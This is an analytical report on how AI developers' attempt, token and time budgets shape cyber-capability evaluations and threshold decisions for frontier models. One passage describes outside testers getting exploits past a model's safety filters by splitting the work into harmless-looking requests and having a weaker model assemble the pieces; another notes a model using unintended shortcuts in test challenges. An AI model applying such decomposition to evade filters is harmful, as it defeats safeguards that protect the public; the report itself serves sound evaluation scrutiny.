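The 29-hour figure also comes from a single run, and a second run might have taken 15 hours or 60. As a rough guide, if half of all runs would succeed within 29 hours and the chance of success were the same in every hour, a run with a 24-hour limit would succeed about 44% of the time (1 − 0.5^(24/29)). The hourly chance is probably lower early in a run, because Astra had to find the flaws before it could combine them. In either case, one 24-hour run would have been a poor basis for a rule-out.

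Hours are also an incomplete measure of the budget. With 64 subagents, 24 hours allows up to 1,536 agent-hours of work, while a single agent gets 24. OpenAI gives the maximum number of subagents but not how many Astra used or how many tokens they consumed. A tester who repeated the browser trial for 41 hours with a single agent could have had 1/64 of the budget and might well have recorded a failure.

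### Are the two findings comparable?

Sol's campaigns lasted several days, probably at least as long as Astra's 41 hours, so a shorter time limit is unlikely to explain why Sol failed and Astra succeeded. A smaller budget of tokens or agents might still explain it. The targets may also have differed, but readers can't check this because OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke. OpenAI has not reported a VulnLMP result for Astra or an expert-led trial of Sol.

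The automated tests do suggest that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. The most useful of them is Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software in OpenAI's own systems. All but one involve flaws that were not publicly known, so neither model could have remembered the answers to those. OpenAI reports that Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. It doesn't give the number of attempts, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference if both models had the same budget.

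OpenAI disclosed less about the budget for Sol than for Astra. The budget matters more for Sol because the strength of that finding depends on how hard OpenAI tried, whereas Astra's successes are evidence of its capability whatever the budget.

### From time limits to token caps

OpenAI also changed the limits on its automated tests between the two cards.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
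|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hardened software | VulnLMP, over several days, budget not published | expert-led trials, 12 hours and 41 hours, up to 64 subagents |
| ExploitGym | time caps of two and six hours | token cap of unstated size, no time cap |
| ExploitBench | five attempts, progress pooled | five attempts, progress pooled, full marks for running arbitrary code |
| Finding | High, below Critical | Critical |

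The two-hour cap in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) was too short. The benchmark gave AI agents known flaws in real software, each with an input that triggers it, and the agents had to write an exploit that runs unauthorised code. They had one attempt of up to two hours at each of the 898 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, but Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%.

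Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with six hours per task for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost nothing after that. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours, with no clear plateau. The shorter limit made the stronger model's score too low but had little effect on the weaker model's, the same pattern AISI found with token budgets.

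These scores were also measured with the software's standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues retested the solved tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of the 157 it had solved and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. A longer time limit raises the count of exploits, but many of them would not work on an ordinary, up-to-date system.

OpenAI ran a slightly smaller version, with 869 tasks, and reported Sol's results under both two-hour and six-hour caps. For Astra, it replaced the time cap with a cap on total tokens, which keeps a slow server from lowering a model's score. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the token cap.

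Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, used a third kind of limit, stopping each attempt after 300 turns. Their benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They argue that a cost limit penalises models with high prices, and that a time limit penalises models whose providers happen to respond slowly that day. To support the point about time limits, they cite a roughly eightfold spread in the number of turns that models took within ExploitGym's two hours.

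The example is weaker than it looks because the eightfold spread seems to compare GPT-5.4, which averaged 444 calls per task, with Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 54 but usually ended its attempts early, after 14 minutes on average. Measured in calls per minute, the spread among all seven models was only about 2.6-fold. That difference is still a reason to avoid time limits, though a turn limit favours models that reason for longer before each action.

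The 300-turn limit does not seem to have mattered for most models. Lee and Brumley found that the eight publicly available models got stuck at many different points, not mainly at the end of the budget. Mythos Preview, the only model that regularly managed to run arbitrary code, usually did so between turns 110 and 200.

Some models stopped before using all their turns, so Lee and Brumley also tried reminding them to continue and to submit partial work. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its attempts ended in technical errors. A budget therefore sets only the maximum amount of work a model may do, and the harness affects how much of it the model uses.

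### What a perfect score leaves out

OpenAI used five attempts per flaw on ExploitBench, while Lee and Brumley used three. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the 300-turn limit. It reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

A model earns full marks for a flaw if it succeeds in at least one of five attempts, so Astra's score does not mean that it succeeded every time. A model that succeeded in 56% of its attempts at each flaw would have an even chance of a perfect score across all 41. Astra's score is still very high, but it doesn't show whether Astra is reliable or merely had enough attempts.

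Once a model scores 100% at the lowest setting, the test cannot show what a larger budget adds. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with newer flaws, which it described on 1 September as 20 high-severity flaws in V8. Astra's best success rate on these was 31.5%.

Part of the drop from 100% to 31.5% probably comes from the scoring. Since 31.5% of 20 flaws is not a whole number, the newer figure is presumably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 31.5% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 85% of the flaws (1 − 0.685⁵). Some flaws are surely harder than others, so the true share is lower, but the two scores are much closer than they appear.

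### Why the cards now show curves

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plots scores across several levels of reasoning effort instead of giving one number, to show readers what a model can do and how much effort that takes. On some cyber tests, it plots scores against output tokens. For SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in two JavaScript engines, it says the purpose is to measure how performance changes with test-time compute.

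Unlike a single score, a curve of score against tokens lets readers compare two models at the same number of tokens, so that a model does not look better simply because it worked for longer. It also shows whether the score was still rising at the largest budget.

The curves count output tokens, which exclude everything the agent reads. A curve that covers several reasoning levels shows how results change when the model thinks more, but not when a tester allows more attempts or a longer campaign. OpenAI gave no curve for VulnLMP, the test on which Sol's rule-out mainly depended.

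### The rule-out for GPT-6 Sol and Luna

On 22 September, OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card and placed both below the Critical threshold. This time it relied on its automated tests. It reports no expert-led trials of either model, and it had already retired VulnLMP.

| Best result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
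| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% | above GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench with newer flaws | below Astra | 5.5% | 0% | 31.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

OpenAI reasoned that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and that Luna did worse. The Safety Advisory Group considered this sufficient. But OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical largely because of VulnLMP, so the September finding depends partly on a test whose budget is unpublished.

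The comparison between the two Sol models also depends on how many tokens each used. GPT-5.6 Sol's best scores on ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro were higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but it used more tokens to reach them. At similar token counts, GPT-6 Sol was ahead on ExploitGym and about level on SEC-Bench Pro. Its lower best scores may therefore reflect stopping sooner rather than weaker hacking ability. If its scores kept rising with a larger token budget, it could overtake the older model.

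Even if GPT-6 Sol overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still be far behind Astra. To match Astra, it would need nearly six times its best success rate on the newer ExploitBench flaws and would have to solve nine more challenges on Sandbox Bench.

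## How does Google DeepMind count attempts?

Google DeepMind counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model captures the flag in at least one attempt, and it has allowed between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyber, but Google placed all three below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). The main evidence for placing Gemini 3 Pro below the CCL was that it completed none of a harder set of 13 challenges. Google has not published how long it let those attempts run.

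### Fifty challenges, thirty commands each

The challenges come from a Google DeepMind research project described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it makes attacks cheaper. Finding a new flaw can take an expert months, which keeps many attackers out. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, picked seven typical kinds of attack and looked for the stages that slow attackers most. They then chose 50 of Irregular's unpublished capture-the-flag tasks that test the skills needed at those stages.

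An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. For each challenge it had 30 interactions with the computer, each limited to one shell command. Rodriguez and colleagues used the model's default settings and ran it in two scaffolds, Google's own and the vendor's. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

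The model often mistyped commands or got stuck trying small variations on the same idea. The limit of thirty commands left it little room to recover from either problem, so a higher limit might have helped somewhat.

Rodriguez and colleagues do not state the number of attempts. Their scores are almost certainly shares of challenges solved, although they describe them as the percentage of successful attempts, which sounds like an average. The rates they report for four groups of skills are 40%, 6.25%, 30% and 11.11%, which match 6 of 15 challenges, 1 of 16, 3 of 10 and 1 of 9, and those add up to exactly 11 of 50. Shares of challenges solved don't show how reliably the model solved any one challenge.

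### Gemini 2.5 and the alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives much more detail on attempts. Deep Think is a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, so a single attempt already includes extra reasoning. Google tested a preliminary implementation on two suites, using a slightly different prompt from the released version's.

| Suite and difficulty | Attempts per challenge | Challenges solved |
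|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence, easy | 10 | 73 of 76 |
| Autonomous offence, medium | 20 | 13 of 13 |
| Autonomous offence, hard | 10 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 32 to 46 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 32 to 46 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 50 | 4 of 12 |

The key-skills suite appears to be the original set of 50 without the two trivial challenges, since the number of challenges at each difficulty matches. Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, since its previous report.

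The number of attempts varied with difficulty, but not consistently. On the key-skills suite, Google gave the hard challenges the most attempts, which makes sense because extra attempts matter most where success is rare. On the older suite, it gave the hard challenges half as many attempts as the medium ones.

Deep Think failed each of the two unsolved easy challenges at least 32 times, even though Google describes easy challenges as being at the level of a college student. It may have lacked a tool rather than a skill. Google later gave Gemini 3 Pro several tools that earlier models did not have, including web search and a way to read long files.

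Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift, and Deep Think still met it. Google responded by deploying safeguards and testing more often. It judged Deep Think to be below the CCL because the model struggled with the harder challenges, which most resemble real attacks. At the time, reaching that CCL meant cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Security experts made the determination after reviewing the scores and the records of individual attempts.

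Google does not disclose the score that triggers the alert. Deep Think met the threshold by solving 4 of 12 hard challenges, so the threshold in August 2025 was presumably no higher than that. There may be no single score, because Google's 2026 framework allows alert thresholds to draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results.

Google could also have said that it could not rule out the CCL. It did so for Deep Think in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category, and added safeguards while it studied the model further. For cyber, it found that the model had not reached the CCL.

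### Gemini 3 Pro on the old challenges

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) omits the older suite because Google thought it added little to the key-skills results. Google focused instead on the 12 hard key-skills challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both as intended. They counted both as solved, as a precaution. Without those two, the score would have been 9 of 12, still a clear improvement.

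The budgets changed between models as well:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hard challenge | 50 in the August card, 100 in the November report | 50 | 75 |
| Steps per attempt | 40 | 40 | more than 40, figure not published |
| Reasoning setting | not stated | parallel thinking | not stated |
| Token budget | not stated | not stated | not stated |
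| Hard challenges solved | 6 of 12, given for "Gemini 2.5 models" | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Alert threshold | reached | reached | reached |
| Cyber uplift CCL | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Google used the most attempts, 200 per challenge, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. Google says it raised the number for newer models to get a better signal on tasks where success is unlikely.

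It is not clear why the Gemini 2.5 models have six hard solves in November when Deep Think, the strongest of them overall, had four in August. Google may have found more solutions by running more attempts. The six solves could also date from before Google made some of the challenges harder.

More attempts probably don't explain the rise from 6 to 11, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer than the 100 attempts that Google lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longer step limit and new tools are more likely to have contributed, and Google warns that they rule out a strict comparison. It says it cares more about measuring its newest models accurately than about keeping the test constant, because older models are further from the thresholds. That seems like the right priority for a threshold determination, although changing the test makes progress between models harder to measure.

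The scaffold was a fairly simple controller program that required the model to summarise what it had just seen and check its strategy before each tool call. If the model produced a badly formed command, the controller returned the error and let it try again up to five times before the step failed. Without these retries, typing mistakes like those Gemini 2.0 Flash made would have used up more of the step limit.

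### The same model at six budgets

To see how much the number of attempts matters under Google's rule, suppose a model has a 3% chance per attempt of solving each of 12 hard challenges. The table shows how many challenges, on average, it would solve at least once, given numbers of attempts that Google has used.

| Attempts per challenge | Challenges solved at least once | Average success per attempt |
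|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 of 12 | 3% |
| 30 | 7.2 of 12 | 3% |
| 50 | 9.4 of 12 | 3% |
| 75 | 10.8 of 12 | 3% |
| 100 | 11.4 of 12 | 3% |
| 200 | 12.0 of 12 | 3% |

The model would seem weak at hard challenges with 10 attempts and close to mastering them with 75. A second model that solves six of the 12 challenges every time and never solves the other six would score 6 of 12 at any of these budgets, with an average success rate of 50%. At 75 attempts, the first model would rank well above the second under Google's rule, even though its average success rate would be far lower.

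Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, with 75 attempts at each, or 900 in total. Anywhere from 11 successful attempts (1.2%) to 825 (92%) would produce that score. Google does not publish the number of successful attempts, so readers cannot tell whether the model solves these challenges reliably or only occasionally.

The generous rule suits an alarm because it picks up an ability that appears only rarely, and a false alarm leads to little more than further testing by Google. It is less suited to Google's other stated purpose for these tests, estimating how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs on average, because that depends on the success rate. If an attempt costs $5, a model that succeeds 3% of the time costs about $167 per success, while one that succeeds every time costs $5. Rodriguez and colleagues had listed success rate and time to completion among the measures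 of cost reduction that an evaluation should produce.

Google did estimate attackers' costs. For Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts on each attack estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google used these estimates to interpret the test results, but it has not published them or explained how a score of 11 out of 12 translates into a cost.

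### The thirteen full attacks

Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it had already worked with the same outside firm on a harder set. Each original challenge tests one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The 13 new ones simulate complete attacks, in which an agent might have to scout a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. The new set also covers all seven kinds of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified.

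Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish. Google called the results preliminary but said they confirmed that the model was below the CCL.

The strength of this evidence depends on the attempt budget. Google does not say whether the 75 attempts listed for Gemini 3 Pro also apply to the new set. If they do, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate at each challenge is about 3.9%, much tighter than OpenAI could get from 16 attempts on its cyber range. If the model had only ten attempts at each new challenge, the bound would be 26%.

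The step limit could matter more. Forty steps may be enough to exploit one known flaw, but they allow an average of only ten commands per stage in a four-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro had a longer limit, but it is unclear whether it was closer to 50 steps or 500. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns in the tests of GPT-5.2-Codex.

Google could have settled much of this by reporting how far the model got, as AISI does for its cyber ranges, but it reports only complete solutions. It checked a sample of attempt records for 12 types of fault, such as tool errors, that could make a capable model fail. It does not report how many attempts ended because they reached the step limit.

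The same report gives a total budget and a margin of error for its test of how well Gemini 3 Pro could do AI research, but not for its cyber results. In the AI research test, Google allowed 16 attempts of two hours each, or 32 hours per task. To calculate the margin of error, it ran 24 attempts and repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them.

### Help for a human attacker

The 13 challenges require a model to carry out a whole attack by itself, but the CCL is about uplift to attackers. A model could fail all 13 and still be very useful to a person who handles the one stage it can't complete.

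Google made a similar point in the Deep Think card, writing that its older tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out the uplift CCL because the model might help people significantly in phases of an attack that the tests did not cover. The new set partly addresses this objection by covering more phases, but it still gives no credit to a model that completes three of four stages.

Google also argued for using the key-skills challenges on the grounds that even partial automation of those skills could reduce the resources an attacker needs. By that reasoning, solving 11 of 12 challenges on separate hard skills is direct evidence of uplift, and is arguably more relevant to the CCL than solving none of the 13 challenges on complete attacks.

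Google's best reply is that the CCL requires more than useful help. Google rewrote the threshold in September 2025, two months before the Gemini 3 Pro report, replacing the tenfold cost reduction with additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could make some skilled tasks much cheaper without causing severe harm if attackers still had to combine those tasks themselves, which is the hardest part. This reply is plausible, but it depends on estimates Google has not published. The rewrite also means that the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 findings are based on different thresholds, even though Google reports both as "CCL not reached".

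Outside testers' findings partly supported Google's assessment. They tested a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and found that it was faster than people at certain tasks, including basic reverse engineering, but did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. Google does not report how many attempts the testers allowed. Passing the alert threshold did have practical consequences, since Google released Gemini 3 Pro with cyber safeguards as a precaution.

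### Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 4

Like Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, although it was better at cyber tasks, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's model card. Google publishes full results in separate safety reports and only summarises them in model cards. After Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, its frontier safety page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

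Google DeepMind returned to a long report for the first Gemini 4 model. The cyber chapter of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on elicitation, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro report put the attempt numbers and scaffold in an appendix. The chapter also has separate sections on the CCL assessment and independent external testing.

Later that month, Google limited access to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports that it went first to vetted cyber defenders through Google's Fairwind Program. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, slightly above the 85.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to be Critical. Even if the companies used similar budgets and harnesses, the scores would not establish whether Carbon had reached Google's CCL, because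 SEC-Bench Pro tests only whether a model can find flaws, while the CCL depends on the harm attackers could do with the model. The restricted release does not establish this either, since Google can limit access as a precaution before a model reaches the CCL.

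## What do attempt budgets decide at Anthropic?

Attempt budgets formally decide very little at Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. In practice, Anthropic does use cyber results to choose a model's safeguards and decide who may use it. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model had broken into real software, and tight test limits could not have cast doubt on that evidence.

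### A policy without a cyber threshold

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two kinds of capability could require stronger protections: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and autonomous research and development. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in an archive of AI governance documents, lists no cyber threshold. According to Anthropic's published log of later changes, the company added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two in March 2025, then revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The log includes no cyber threshold. Anthropic has therefore tracked hacking ability since at least October 2024 without setting a formal threshold for it in this policy.

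Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite made ruling out capabilities less important for the other risks too. Previously, Anthropic sorted tests by whether they could rule a capability in or out. It must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic applies the policy to misaligned behaviour, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons in the Mythos Preview system card, the first under the new rules, and covers cyber in a separate chapter.

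Anthropic seems to have a cyber threshold in another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, refers to a "Tier 2" for cyber that appears to come from that framework. Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", but that the results were strong enough for it to add safeguards. It seems to have added them on its own judgement, without finding that the model had reached Tier 2.

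In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N (making several attempts and keeping the best), though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also admitted that it could not confidently predict, with its methods, how large a safety buffer its tests provided. Neither admission was specifically about cyber.

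### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

For the cyber tests in the April card, Anthropic turned extended thinking off and left reasoning effort at its default, though the model had a "think" tool that let it reason between actions. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, calls for the highest-capability settings. Anthropic gives the number of attempts for each test but no token budget, step limit or time limit.

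Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at each challenge and succeeded in all 350. Older models had 30 attempts per challenge. *Cybench*, a web page that transcribes the card's chart, gives their pass@1 scores as 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In the April card, Opus 4.6's pass@1 score on Cybench rounds to 100% over 1,050 attempts, so it failed at most five of them. This doesn't support AI World's contrast, in which Opus 4.6 reaches about 100% only at pass@30 and Mythos Preview does so on the first attempt. Anthropic warns that the new scores may differ from earlier ones because it found that its grader had marked some correct answers wrong. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 card, meaning the test was too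 easy to track further progress.

Anthropic gave the model one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, where an agent must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description. Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. With so many tasks, the standard error is about one percentage point, so one attempt per task was enough to show that the newer model was better. The results don't show how many of the roughly 250 tasks Mythos Preview failed it would have solved on a second attempt.

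The third test used flaws in Firefox 147. Anthropic sorted crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts starting from each, 250 in total. The model had to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that ran its own code. The setup left out the browser's process sandbox, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

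Before Anthropic turned this into a formal test, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, its success rate was about 0.7%. At that rate, a tester would have had a 6.5% chance of seeing a success in ten attempts and an 81% chance in 250.

Mythos Preview succeeded much more reliably, but almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever category it started from. The 250 attempts therefore gave good evidence of how reliably the model exploits those two flaws, but less evidence of the range of flaws it can exploit. Anthropic ran the test again without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. In all, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

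Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had identified them as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other flaws more thoroughly once they were gone. If so, the model failed some of the original tests because it used its budget on flaws it could not exploit.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

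Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The model had found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers with little human steering. Defenders could use this ability to find and fix flaws, but a general release would also have given it to attackers, so Anthropic limited access to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic monitored how partners used the model but did not block requests, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers.

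The benchmark scores were secondary because Anthropic had already concluded that nearly all its capture-the-flag tests were too easy for the model and that work on real software was more informative. The model's finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, according to AI World.

Long or repeated runs may well have produced these finds, but Anthropic does not say in the card how many runs it used or how long they were, and refers readers to a separate post. The budget hardly mattered for the release decision, because Anthropic did not have to infer anything from failures. It would matter more for estimating how many attackers could afford to do the same.

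In outside testing, Mythos Preview completed one cyber range, probably AISI's The Last Ones, but failed to complete another, which simulated industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

Anthropic treats these outside results inconsistently. It calls them a lower bound, because performance was still improving at the token limit and would probably have improved further with more tokens. But it also says that the model's failure to finish the industrial range within that limit bounds how much the model improved. The failure can't be an upper bound on the model's ability if more tokens might have let it finish. The inconsistency had no practical effect here, since Anthropic restricted the model anyway. A company with a formal cyber threshold could have misclassified a model by reasoning the same way.

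### Harder tests and explicit limits

By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using Cybench and CyberGym. In the Claude Opus 5 card, it instead reported five other capability tests, along with AISI's range results. The September card for Mythos 5.1 had four capability tests, two of them with explicit limits on attempt length.

| Test | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
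| Cybench | 35 tasks, 10 attempts each, pass@1 | dropped |
| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks, 1 attempt each, pass@1 | dropped as saturated |
| Firefox 147 | 50 categories, 5 attempts each | 50 categories, 5 attempts each |
| ExploitBench | not included | 41 flaws, 5 attempts each in two modes, 300 steps |
| OSS-Fuzz | not included | about 830 starting points, attempts not stated |
| ExploitGym | not included | 869 tasks, limits of 2 and 6 hours, attempts not stated |

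Anthropic ran ExploitBench in two modes to see whether Mythos 5.1 was stopping too soon. In the plain mode, an attempt ended when the model chose to stop or reached 300 steps. In the other mode, the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without a full exploit. These reminders raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 progress markers. Stopping early therefore had little effect on the model's score, but the results do not show how it would perform with more than 300 steps.

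Anthropic's ExploitBench scores are not comparable with OpenAI's because OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic's main figure is the average for a single attempt. Across both modes, Mythos 5.1 ran arbitrary code in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. At that rate, five attempts at each flaw could produce at least one full exploit for 54% to about 98% of the flaws, depending on how evenly the successes were spread.

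OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, is closer to a search for unknown flaws. The model gets a starting point in fully patched open-source software and no hint about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic describes the result as a step up from both. The lead over Opus 5 is probably real, but the lead over Mythos 5 could easily be chance with counts this small.

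Seventeen successes from 830 starting points is a rate of about 2%. At a rate that low, the number of successes could depend heavily on the number of attempts, which Anthropic does not state.

On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, so it too has little room left to measure progress. ExploitGym is harder, and Anthropic reports results at both time limits, which lets readers see what four more hours add. One weakness is that the model under test also judges whether its exploit used the intended flaw.

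### Choosing safeguards by comparison

Anthropic has no pass mark, so it sets a new model's cyber safeguards largely by comparing the model with earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it the stricter safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, but allowed it to search source code for flaws.

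A comparison between models needs an attempt budget that reveals their differences, even if it doesn't match an attacker's. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found at least one flaw in 79% to 80% of attempts, and they differed only on the harder task of exploitation. Short attempts can also hide differences, because newer models tend to gain more from long ones. A developer could then give a new model the same safeguards as a weaker one, even after testing both under identical limits.

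Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with filters that block potentially harmful hacking work. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users. Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, so the tests measure what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

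Anthropic also judges whether an attacker can get past the filters, partly from failed attempts. In its internal test, an automated attacker may make up to 400 calls to the protected model and can return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many tasks, and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it obtained an exploit by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model help put the pieces together. Anthropic argues that the weaker models could probably have produced comparable results on their own.

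Anthropic thus still relies on a kind of rule-out for public release, but what it tries to rule out is a serious failure of the safeguards. The attempt budget matters here too, because seventy-four hours of testing by one firm is substantial, but a public model faces many more people for much longer. Anthropic accepts that its filters will not be perfect and keeps looking for ways to bypass them.

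The same arrangement applies to the current models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong cyber safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found the new model better at discovering vulnerabilities.

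In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's judgements under the scaling policy "a function of vibes", but says the vibes are usually good. On biology, Mowshowitz asks what score would have triggered the next threshold. This complaint applies more strongly to cyber, because the policy has no cyber threshold.

### Sixty hours on one signature scheme

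Three months after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic published a result that shows what the same model could do with a much larger budget. The target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is authentic). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that some of the university's researchers helped design HAWK. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

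Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack on HAWK, whose security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK until Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security. No deployed product used the scheme, and its designers withdrew it from the competition, as Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports.

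Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and access to published research. A single researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattice cryptography, supervised them and mostly gave advice on project management. Having more than one agent helped, because one dismissed the key idea as infeasible and another found a way to make it work.

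Anthropic spent a similar amount on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, weakened to seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. The table compares both projects with the longest attempts in the cyber tests.

| Work | Limit or length of one attempt | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, September card | 300 steps | not stated |
| ExploitGym, September card | 6 hours | not stated |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 100 million tokens | $85, for Claude Opus 4.6 |
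| HAWK attack | 60 hours, several agents | $100,000 |
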